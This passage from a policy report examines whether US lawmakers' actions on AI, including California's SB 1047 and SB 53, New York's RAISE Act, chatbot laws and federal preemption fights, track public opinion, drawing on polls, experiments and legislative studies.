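In Taiwan, it is hard to tell whether legislators paid any attention to what the citizens had said. Researchers elsewhere have studied lawmakers more directly, by sending them emails or poll results and watching what they did, by surveying them, or by analyzing their tweets and speeches. None of the experiments that measured votes were about AI, and the studies on AI mostly measured attention or opinions.

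### Does Congress follow the public on Twitter?

For *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) collected 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019 and 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress. Schiff searched these by keyword for three themes: economic innovation, ethics (covering bias, human rights and safety) and competition with other countries. Schiff also counted *New York Times* articles on AI to track media attention.

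The simplest version of the method counts tweets week by week and checks whether the two counts rise and fall together:

Congress's tweets this week = a + b × the public's tweets this week + e

The slope b is how many more tweets about AI Congress posts when the public posts one more, and e is everything else. Busy weeks tend to come one after another, and both counts could be growing for unrelated reasons, so the model lets e carry over from one week to the next. This keeps two rising trends from automatically looking connected.

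In weeks when the public posted one standard deviation more than usual, Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets than its average of 6.7.

| Theme | Share of public tweets on AI | Share of Congress's tweets on AI | Increase in Congress's tweets | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets on AI | 100% | 100% | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 19% | 28% | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 5% | 28% | 13.1% | 0.149 |
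| Competition | 4% | 13% | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress's attention to AI in general and to its economic side, but not to its ethics. The conclusion about ethics has weaker support. The estimate for ethics is not statistically significant and is seven points smaller than the estimate for innovation, but that gap is well within statistical error. The public may have had some influence on attention to ethics that the data were too sparse to detect.

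It is also unclear whether the public was leading Congress or Congress was leading the public. When the same model was run in the other direction, more posting by Congress was associated with only a 2.4% increase in public tweets. Schiff takes this difference as a sign that outside events don't explain the whole pattern. But when two counts move together in the same week, the correlation is the same whichever we call the cause, and the p-values for the two directions are nearly identical, at 0.003 and 0.002. The percentages probably differ mostly because Congress posted only a few tweets a week, and that count varies much more, relative to its average, than the public's 31,000.

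A second model gives better evidence on the direction of influence. It treats each group's attention as depending on what the public, Congress and the newspaper did in the previous two weeks. Public attention explained 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention, while Congress had no such influence on the public. But the model can't rule out a common cause. If both were reacting to the same news, the public would still seem to lead, because people can tweet about a scandal within minutes, while a congressional office may take a week to approve a statement.

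People who put #AI in their tweets are also unrepresentative of the public, and probably more enthusiastic about the technology than most. Over the three years, the share of Congress's AI tweets that mentioned ethics rose from almost nothing to about half, while the public's share rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Something other than these Twitter users must have drawn Congress's attention to ethics, plausibly academics and civil-society groups.

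Schiff's result differs from that of an earlier study by Barberá and colleagues, which covered 100 policy topics and found that the general public did not lead Congress's priorities. AI may be an exception, or may have been one only while it was new. Schiff's data end almost three years before ChatGPT's release, and 1.5 extra tweets a week from 535 members of Congress is weak evidence of an effect on legislation.

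### Telling legislators what their voters want

In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 New Mexico residents about the governor's spending proposals for a special legislative session in the summer of 2008. They then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinion.

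This is responsiveness in the causal sense. It also suggests that legislators sometimes ignore public opinion because they don't know what it is. National polls on AI may not help much, since state legislators can always suspect that their own district is different.

Later experiments were less encouraging. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2020) invited 2,346 legislators to use an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions, based on a large 2016 survey. Despite a lot of outreach, only 11% opened it in the first study and 2.3% in the second. Those who opened it were no better at judging what their constituents thought.

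The two results may both be right. Butler and Nickerson gave legislators a few figures about proposals they were about to vote on, while Kalla and Porter asked them to visit a website of general survey data. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a legislator could follow a poll on one bill without becoming a better judge of opinion in general. For AI, this suggests giving legislators a short local poll about a specific bill just before the vote. Nobody seems to have tried that in an experiment.

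There also seems to be no published study comparing what legislators think their voters want on AI with what those voters say they want. Research on other subjects gives reason to expect legislators to misjudge their voters. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the political scientist Alexander Furnas said that government officials, lobbyists and media figures assume the public agrees with them more than it does. If elected politicians do the same, those who are excited about AI may not realize how many of their constituents are worried about it.

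Correcting politicians' beliefs about their constituents doesn't always change what the politicians want. In the same interview, Adam Thal explained that politicians overestimate how many of their constituents struggle financially, but don't change their opinions when they learn the truth. However, *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices* reports an experiment with 534 state legislators, who greatly overestimated how many of the other party's voters supported undemocratic practices. Those who received accurate figures became less supportive of such practices themselves.

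In practice, lawmakers often learn about polls from people who want something from them. In an April 2026 memo, *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen warned that any lawmaker who sides with AI and big technology companies is "on the wrong side of public opinion."

Public Citizen is right in its memo that most voters in both parties want regulation. But it also says that they overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and support "aggressive regulation or prohibition", grouping together two very different policies. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, most voters preferred mandatory standards to a ban. A legislator who relied on the memo would know that most voters want regulation, but might badly misjudge how restrictive they want it to be.

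### Briefing lawmakers directly

Campaigners can also skip the public and try to inform lawmakers themselves. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, two political scientists at Purdue University, tested how to get legislators interested in AI. Together with a nonpartisan think tank on AI, they sent one of six emails, chosen at random, to each of about 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Every email invited the legislator to a webinar, but the rest of the content varied:

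- Some emails told a story, for instance about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, or about the race between the United States and China.
- Some offered neutral expert information with a fact sheet.
- The control email only described the think tank and linked to its website.

The researchers counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Stories raised engagement by about 30% over the control email, and expert information worked about as well. Legislators responded as much to messages about social and ethical issues as to ones about the economy and geopolitics, regardless of party. This makes a general lack of interest among politicians a less likely explanation for Congress's weaker response to public tweets about ethics.

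The 30% is a relative increase. If 10 out of 100 legislators would have responded to the control email, 13 would respond to a story. Part of the increase may come from the links, because an article about a wrongful arrest is more tempting to click on than an organization's home page. Clicks also don't show how legislators will vote, since someone who opens a fact sheet may forget it by the next day, use it to argue against a bill, or be an assistant with no say in the matter.

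Engagement was much higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, which presumably need outside help least. It was also higher in states that had not yet passed a law on AI. A campaign with a small budget would therefore get more attention per email from well-staffed legislatures in states without an AI law.

*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) reports an experiment on whether information changes what legislators do with bills on veterans' policy. A staff member of a state legislature's Veterans Caucus gave lawmakers technical, nonpartisan, one-on-one briefings on randomly selected bills. Legislators were 60% more likely to cosponsor the bills they had been briefed on. One briefing was critical because the bill had a drafting flaw, and legislators who heard it were less likely to cosponsor that bill or vote for it.

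If briefings on AI worked this well, a few hundred conversations might do more for a bill than a national advertising campaign, but Zelizer's setting was unusually favorable. Bills for veterans rarely have powerful opponents, and legislators had reason to trust the colleague who gave the briefings. An AI company that opposed a testing requirement would send its own experts. The briefings also had the largest effects when the staff member and the legislator were similar. They convinced mainly legislators who were already inclined to support a bill, which increased polarization.

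Like the New Mexico experiment, this one doesn't seem to have been repeated for AI. The webinar for state legislators comes closest, but the researchers measured interest in the webinar and not what happened to any bill afterwards.

Officials seem to want more information about AI. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023 for *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*. Many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two surveys, and Democrats were more supportive than Republicans in both years.

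An increase of 18 percentage points is far too large to be sampling error. But Hatz and colleagues surveyed different people each time, so some of the change could come from who chose to answer. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and officials, like the public, could have tried it or read about it. The surveys can't show whether officials followed their voters or reacted to the same news.

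### How early AI laws passed without a party fight

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied state laws on AI from 2019 to 2022. They read the records of hearings and votes in four cases, one of which covers two Illinois bills.

| Bill | What it required | Who was involved | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to information about algorithms that assess defendants before trial | A trade group for bail insurers helped draft it | Unanimous |
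| Illinois, 2019 | Employers must tell applicants and get their consent before AI analyzes video interviews | No witnesses at the House committee | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Employers that rely only on AI to choose whom to interview must report applicants' race and ethnicity | Debate over the burden on small businesses | Some Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers must test their algorithms for discrimination and report the results | Civil rights and consumer groups for, insurers against | Along party lines |
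| Colorado, 2022 | A pause on new facial recognition for police and public schools | Six academics for, two industry witnesses against | Republicans divided |

Courts can use algorithms to decide which defendants are safe to release before trial. This threatens companies that insure bail, because defendants released without bail don't need their product. The American Bail Coalition, which represents these companies, was central to drafting and amending an Idaho bill on these algorithms. The bill's sponsor, a Republican, worried about people accepting "black box" technology in criminal justice.

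At first, the bill also required proof that the algorithms were free of bias. Some legislators denied that racial bias was a problem, and a representative of defense lawyers objected that the existing bail system was itself unfair. The sponsor then agreed to focus on transparency, and the proof requirement was removed. Every legislator who voted supported the revised bill.

Idaho's law opening government algorithms to inspection would probably have done well in a poll. Comparing the two would have made the law look like a success for public opinion, although an industry protecting its business did much to get it passed. The law was probably congruent with public opinion, but there is no sign that lawmakers were responding to it. Ordinary voters also play little part in Jacobson and colleagues' account of the other cases, where companies, advocacy groups and academics did most of the talking.

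These bills benefited from the lack of a recognizable Republican or Democratic position on AI. Supporters could choose which existing debate to attach a bill to, a tactic the researchers call subsystem shopping. In Colorado, a bill about police use of facial recognition could have turned into the usual argument about crime, but it also covered schools, and most of the witnesses for it were academics. Some Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill a year earlier supported this one.

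### Why agreement became harder

The two Illinois bills show how agreement can disappear as requirements grow. Telling applicants about AI costs an employer little. Reporting their race costs more and raises an older dispute about discrimination, even though the 2021 bill had no means of enforcement. Republicans may have accepted the first law partly because it implied that using AI in hiring was fine, and Democrats because they hoped to strengthen it later. Both parties can therefore support a bill while disagreeing about what should come next.

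Jacobson and her coauthors found a similar pattern in a survey of state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. About 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 73% considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties differed more on the means:

- 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most other respondents in both parties wanted less formal oversight.
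- Republicans were 31 percentage points less supportive of building up the government's own expertise in AI.
- 51% of Democrats thought that the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans.

The survey also asked legislators whom it was most important to listen to on AI. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, and members of the public somewhat higher. Democrats gave more weight to academics and the federal government. On ethical and social questions, both parties ranked academics second on average. These rankings are self-reported and may overstate the public's influence, since few politicians would tell a researcher that they ignore the public.

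Only 129 legislative offices answered, about 2% of those invited, and roughly 43 of them were Democratic. Percentages for Democrats could therefore be off by about 15 points in either direction from chance alone. The people who answered may also have been unusually interested in AI. The case studies cover only bills that passed, so they would leave out any bills that party conflict blocked before a vote.

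In 2022, the facial recognition company Clearview AI had little experience lobbying legislators, and its users did not unite behind it. Lobbying has since become more coordinated, and AI developers have become more skilled at it. Legislators are also considering stronger rules, which already divided their parties in 2021.

It is less clear that voters have divided in the same way. Jacobson and colleagues cite growing partisan differences in public opinion on AI governance. But the political scientist Matt Levendusky, commenting on the Annenberg Public Policy Center's early 2026 survey, called the relative lack of partisan division on AI "particularly striking" and said that the public was waiting to see what politicians would do. If he is right, legislators who split along party lines on AI are not simply copying their voters, and may even cause voters to split as people adopt their party's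 position.

### What parliaments say about AI and jobs

Newer evidence from other countries also suggests that politicians and voters have different priorities. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to find the 5,317 speeches that connected AI or automation with work, and to classify what each speaker feared, hoped for and proposed. In a check of 538 speeches, the model and a person agreed 98% of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work.

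The subject is growing from a very low base. Speeches about AI and work rose from about 0.2% of all speeches in 2023 to about 0.6% in early 2026. When speakers proposed a response, this is what they mentioned:

| Response | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Promoting AI through investment, infrastructure and support for firms | 55.2% |
| Regulating or restricting AI | 21.8% |
| Training workers | 20.6% |
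| Compensating workers, for example with income support | 2.3% |

Only part of the 21.8% was about protecting workers from AI on the job. The largest share of it (36%) concerned copyright and the creative industries. Only 13% concerned problems that people might notice at their own workplace, such as algorithms that manage workers.

In these speeches, promoting AI came up two and a half times as often as restricting it, whereas participants in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment leaned toward safety over innovation. This may point to a gap between politicians and the public in Germany and the United States, where the public strongly preferred safety but parliamentary speakers leaned strongly toward describing AI as an opportunity. But the comparison is loose, because the experiment covered policing and warfare as well as work, and a politician who talks about investment in one speech may vote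 for safety rules the next day. Chueri and Törnberg say that their data can't establish a gap between parties and the public.

Parties differed much more in how they described AI than in how often they talked about it.

| Party family | View of AI's effect on work | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat, in about 90% of speeches with a clear view | Regulation |
| Green | More often a threat | Evenly split between regulation and promotion |
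| Social democratic | Threat and opportunity about equally | Promotion, on balance |
| Liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical right | Opportunity, in 80–86% of speeches with a clear view | Promotion |

Radical right parties talk about AI and national competitiveness rather than warning about jobs. Earlier research found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for these parties, so we would expect such warnings if parties simply repeated their voters' worries. Worried voters may support them for other reasons, such as immigration, in which case the parties can keep their votes without offering anything on AI.

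Parties in government were also more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity and to favor promoting it, even after adjusting for party family, country and year. Opposition parties leaned more toward regulation. An opposition party that responds to public worry about AI may therefore have other priorities once it can pass laws. However, the study compares different parties, so it doesn't show that taking office changes a party's position.

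## Public majorities and AI laws

The AI laws politicians enact matter more than their speeches about AI. Pollsters asked Americans about some AI bills while lawmakers were deciding on them, so we can check whether the outcome matched what the majority wanted. Where the outcome changed, we can also check whether public opinion changed first.

### Rival polls on SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and add safeguards. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In the months before the veto, both sides published polls.

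The highest support came from polls that the bill's co-sponsors paid for. In May, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). Respondents read that companies would have to test their most powerful AI before release and prevent harms such as biological weapons or a shutdown of the power grid, and 77% were in favor. In September, another co-sponsor had YouGov show voters nationwide almost the same text, and 78% supported the bill (Economic Security Project Action, *Registered Voter Omnibus*, 2024). Neither text included an argument against the bill.

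The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a very different poll, summarized in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) for the polling firm Bold Decision. Respondents read that the bill would create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", that small startups could be fined tens of millions of dollars for not following the orders of "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California. One question earlier, they had read that AI could bring the state up to 11 million new jobs. The text gave no argument for the bill, and only 28% supported it.

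The part about small startups was misleading. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out, the requirements applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. The Chamber told The American Prospect that the question used the bill's language about penalties.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for regulation, presented arguments from both sides in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) and found 59% support for the bill in July. Its next poll, *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes*, found 65%. After critics objected to AIPI's wording, it wrote another questionnaire with Dean Ball, a researcher skeptical of regulating AI. That poll, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it*, found 62% support.

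| Poll in 2024 | Respondents | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-sponsor, May | 800 likely California voters | 77% | – | – |
| AIPI, July | California voters | 59% | 20% | 75% |
| AIPI, early August | California voters | 65% | 25% | 72% |
| Promoted by the Chamber, August | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% | 46% | 38% |
| Co-sponsor, September | 1,136 registered US voters | 78% | 12% | 87% |
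| AIPI with Ball, September | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% | 25% | 71% |

Support among likely California voters differed by 49 percentage points between the May poll and the Chamber's. Opinion can't have moved that far and back in four months, so many people must have formed their view from the description they had just read. The questionnaire that AIPI wrote with Ball is the best guide to what voters thought after hearing both sides.

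Even in that poll, support for the bill depended on the question and wasn't always a majority. When voters considered a longer set of arguments, 54% agreed more with the bill's supporters. When they read who was on each side, 48% agreed more with the supporters and 33% with the opponents.

Pollsters can also get a large number by leaving out an option for people who aren't sure, as YouGov did in its second question. It asked whether Newsom should sign the bill or reject it, and 80% said he should sign. Support had risen only 2 points from 78%, while opposition had risen 8 points, so most of the people who had been unsure seem to have chosen rejection.

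The two sides' polls also produced different results on whether California should act at all. In the Chamber's poll, voters preferred federal to state policy by 51% to 25%. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did not act, and 34% wanted to leave AI to the federal government. Many voters may prefer a national law but not want to wait for one.

### From the veto to SB 53

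The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. In it, a co-sponsor's lawyer said that "the vast majority of Californians support this bill". So lawmakers heard about the polls, at least from campaigners.

Newsom's veto went against every poll in the table except the Chamber's. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in risky settings. He mentioned no polls, but this is weak evidence about his motives, because few politicians would say they had ignored voters when explaining a veto.

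Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The American Prospect reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz hired a lobbyist with personal ties to Newsom. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill, and former House speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed it. Some of the opposition may have been based on misunderstanding. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argues that false claims about the text influenced the final amendments.

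Lobbying explains the veto better than public opinion does, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the legislature faced many of the same lobbyists and still passed the bill. Newsom may also have believed his own objections.

After the veto, Newsom asked researchers led by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, to propose guardrails (Fortune (2024)). The group published its report in June 2025, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on its recommendations. The state Senate passed a version 37 to 0. Newsom signed the final version on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto.

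SB 53 is much weaker. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes it as a "very light-touch approach" and lists changes made to satisfy opponents.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developers must test for the ability to cause critical harm | Developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risk, but the law sets no standard |
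| Safeguards | Developers must add reasonable ones | Developers must describe theirs and follow their own published plan |
| Outside audits | Required | Removed from the bill |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Developers that use very large amounts of computing power and have over $500 million in annual revenue |

The maximum fine in SB 53 fell from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was in the legislature. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). Several business groups opposed it or wanted more changes, and parts of the industry spent millions on a last-minute campaign against it (Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*). After it became law, Meta called it "a positive step" (KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency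 Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*).

Public opinion doesn't explain why the outcome changed between 2024 and 2025, because a majority had already supported the stronger 2024 bill. The bill had changed, and an expert group chosen by Newsom had recommended the new approach. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025) credits that group's report and the lack of federal action, and cites no polls. It mentions the public only to say that the law is supposed to "build public trust". The 2025 Carnegie California AI Survey, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the broadest statewide survey on AI so far, came out after the signing.

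SB 53 therefore only partly matches the 2024 polls. Voters had supported mandatory testing and safeguards, but the law instead requires developers to disclose information and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

### New York copied California

New York's legislature passed its own law on advanced AI, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes what happened next. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with one nearly identical to SB 53, and legislators negotiated some of their provisions back in:

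- Companies must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.
- They must report when they reasonably believe that an incident has happened, even if they aren't certain.
- A new state office oversees AI developers and can make rules.
- Safety plans must describe in detail how a company handles risks.

Legislators gave up a ban on releasing unsafe models. They also gave up a definition based on computing costs, which would have covered young companies that spend a lot on AI but have little revenue.

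The sponsors' announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), quotes expert reports and says that technology lobbyists and investors spent millions opposing the bill, but it cites no polls. National surveys have found large majorities in favor of mandatory testing, so the dropped ban on unsafe releases was probably closer to what most people want than the disclosure rules that remained.

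Industry seemed satisfied with the compromise. OpenAI's Chris Lehane called it "a real step towards forging a national standard", according to WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence* (2025). Tech:NYC (2025), a New York industry group, welcomed the alignment with California. Companies that can't prevent regulation altogether may still prefer laws that are similar to one another.

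Illinois has since passed a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's governor started from California's wording, which we wouldn't expect if each state had simply been responding to its own voters. New York's law seems to have been shaped more by California's than by anything New Yorkers had recently learned.

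The law is now taking effect. Developers must register by January 1, 2027, and can face fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). The new office got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). At the time, Governor Hochul also said the state could require safeguards such as a kill switch.

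### Chatbots and children

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, followed lawsuits by individual families. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. State senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 a few months later, and Garcia campaigned for it. In August 2025, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI. The legislature passed the bill the next month by large majorities, and Newsom signed it in October.

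Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could be misled. They must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and they must regularly remind children that the chatbot isn't human. People harmed by violations can sue.

On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conversations. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, supported the bill, and technology companies opposed it. Newsom said the bill could end up banning children from using chatbots altogether. As with SB 1047, he rejected the stricter proposal and signed a milder one.

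In a national survey earlier that year, 70% of voters said Congress should not block state rules on AI and technology because doing so could weaken protections for children online (Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*). But the question included a reason to agree and none to disagree, and it didn't mention a particular chatbot rule.

The deaths and lawsuits probably helped cause both public concern and the law. Parents who read about Adam Raine may have become more worried about chatbots, and legislators read the same news and met Garcia in person. Even if support for chatbot rules rose in 2025, legislators may have acted because of the families rather than the voters. New York has followed here too. BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* reported in November 2026 that Hochul had signed laws restricting children's use of chatbots.

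### Colorado passed a law and then replaced it

Colorado's Democratic legislature passed the state's AI Act in May 2024. The Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed it but publicly expressed reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

They had trouble agreeing on how to do this. Technology companies and other businesses said the act would be too costly, while consumer and labor groups defended its protections against discrimination. In August 2025, the legislature postponed the act's start to June 30, 2026. In December 2025, Donald Trump singled out Colorado's act for criticism in an executive order against state AI laws. In March 2026, a working group that Polis had convened proposed a replacement, and the legislature then passed the narrower law that takes effect in January 2027.

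There is little evidence that public opinion influenced these events. Stanford's deliberative poll on the act's proposals took place in October 2025, after the delay and five months before the working group reported. It could have informed the replacement, but there is no sign that it did. There is also no evidence that Coloradans had turned against the original act. Its costs fell on organized businesses that could explain them to legislators, while its benefits would have gone to people who might not know that an algorithm had rejected them for a job.

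### The Senate votes 99 to 1

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a large budget bill by a single vote. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known the moratorium was in it.

In Common Sense Media's survey of 1,022 voters, 59% opposed putting a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the budget bill. Republicans also opposed it, 50% to 31%. Common Sense Media was campaigning against preemption, but the question described the provision fairly plainly, so the result doesn't depend much on who asked.

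On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, the clearest match between a public majority and a vote in Congress on AI. An issue on which 59% of voters agree doesn't normally unite 99 senators, and the margin came partly from a failed negotiation. Republican senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz had agreed on a five-year version, but Blackburn withdrew her support because it didn't sufficiently protect children and artists. Once it was clear the moratorium would fail, even Cruz voted to remove it.

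State officials had also pressured the Senate. Forty attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against the moratorium, as had 17 Republican governors. These officials had their own reason to oppose it, since it would have taken away some of their power. Senators may have considered voters' views too, but the vote would probably have gone the same way without any published polls.

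### Later attempts at preemption

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn, this time through the annual defense bill. Congress passed the bill in December without preemption but with provisions on how the military uses AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Trump signed his executive order on December 11. Legisletter's *AI Regulation* lists bills in both chambers that would cancel the order, and others that would make preemption law.

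By mid-2026, proposals to preempt state AI laws usually included federal safety rules. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft called the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Its three-year preemption clause was aimed at state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was the best federal framework for AI safety yet proposed, but argued in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that preemption made it harmful overall.

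On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's core as the FRONTIER Act. Getting from draft to bill took seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls fast for Congress. The first version would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, 2026, in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

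AI companies also wrote their own proposals. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. So a company can ask for regulation, as most voters do, and still want less of it than other proposals would impose.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three main proposals in Congress as of December 4, 2026:

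| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Two Democrats and one Republican |
| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main power | Government can block dangerous models | Companies need approval before release | Government sets safety standards and can limit how fast capabilities grow |
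| Status | Not law | Not law | Discussion draft, not law |

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Obernolte hasn't formally signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act. The proposals match majority opinion much better than the 2025 moratorium did, but they are still only proposals, and most of the SAFE AI Act wouldn't apply until 18 months after passage.

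### Did Congress move because the public did?

The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI barely changed between June 2025 and June 2026. Over roughly the same period, the debate in Congress went from blocking state AI laws to licensing AI models, a shift too large for the change in opinion to explain.

AI's growing importance to voters may explain more of it, though the issue still ranked low. Politicians could also have expected voters to care more by the November midterms. Lawmakers from both parties now mention voters. In December, Trahan argued that Democrats should deliver the guardrails voters are asking for, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, argued that his party should answer voters' worries about AI. They were writing for a series on the 2028 election, where we would expect politicians to talk about voters, but their arguments are still more direct evidence of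 attention to public opinion than anything in the official explanations of SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

Incidents fit the timing better than public opinion does. Bullock dates a remarkable shift in Washington, especially in the Trump administration, to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and its hacking abilities. In July, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days of the Hugging Face incident, according to The Framework (2026), a podcast on AI policy. Few voters could have learned about the incident and changed their minds so quickly, and a month later most participants in Engagious' dial tests still hadn't heard of it. Lawmakers seem to have reacted directly to the news.

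Advocates combine these causes when they lobby. In September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate for binding safety standards. Its letter relied mainly on the summer's incidents and on whistleblowers. It mentioned "rising public concern" only once, as a reason not to replace strong state laws with weak federal ones.

### Which state bills pass?

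Individual bills can be unusual, so it helps to look at many at once. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, found 181 state bills on AI from 2018 to 2022, of which only 27 (15%) became law. They then estimated which conditions went with a state adopting its first AI law in a given year. Their model has this form:

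log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × unemployment + b₂ × Democratic control + …

Here p is the probability that the state adopts a law that year, and p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds. Raising a factor by one unit multiplies the odds by e to the power of that factor's coefficient.

- **Unemployment** had a coefficient of −1.04. Each additional percentage point went with odds only e^−1.04 = 0.35 times as high.
- **Democratic control** of the whole state government had a coefficient of 2.19, which means odds about nine times as high. But this estimate is very uncertain. The data are compatible with anything from slightly lower odds to odds 100 times as high.
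- **Inflation** also went with fewer laws. The model used the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year, so this result rests on comparing a handful of years, some of them during the pandemic.

Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators avoided AI in bad economic times because they thought voters saw it as a threat to jobs. This would be a kind of responsiveness to voters, but the model does not include data on what voters thought about AI. Unemployment could also have kept legislatures busy with other problems. And if voters feared for their jobs, legislators could also have responded with more regulation.

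The study counts very different laws together. Some protected consumers, while others created a committee to study AI's economic benefits. Parinandi and colleagues found that individual Democrats were more likely than Republicans to vote for the consumer protection bills, but there was no clear party difference on the rest. Votes on AI also became more partisan over the period, and by the end they split the parties more than the average vote did.

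Party control may help explain why California, New York, Colorado and Illinois, all governed by Democrats, passed some of the strongest AI laws. But it can't explain why Newsom vetoed one Democratic bill and signed another, or why Hochul rewrote a bill her own party had passed.

### The EU and the UK

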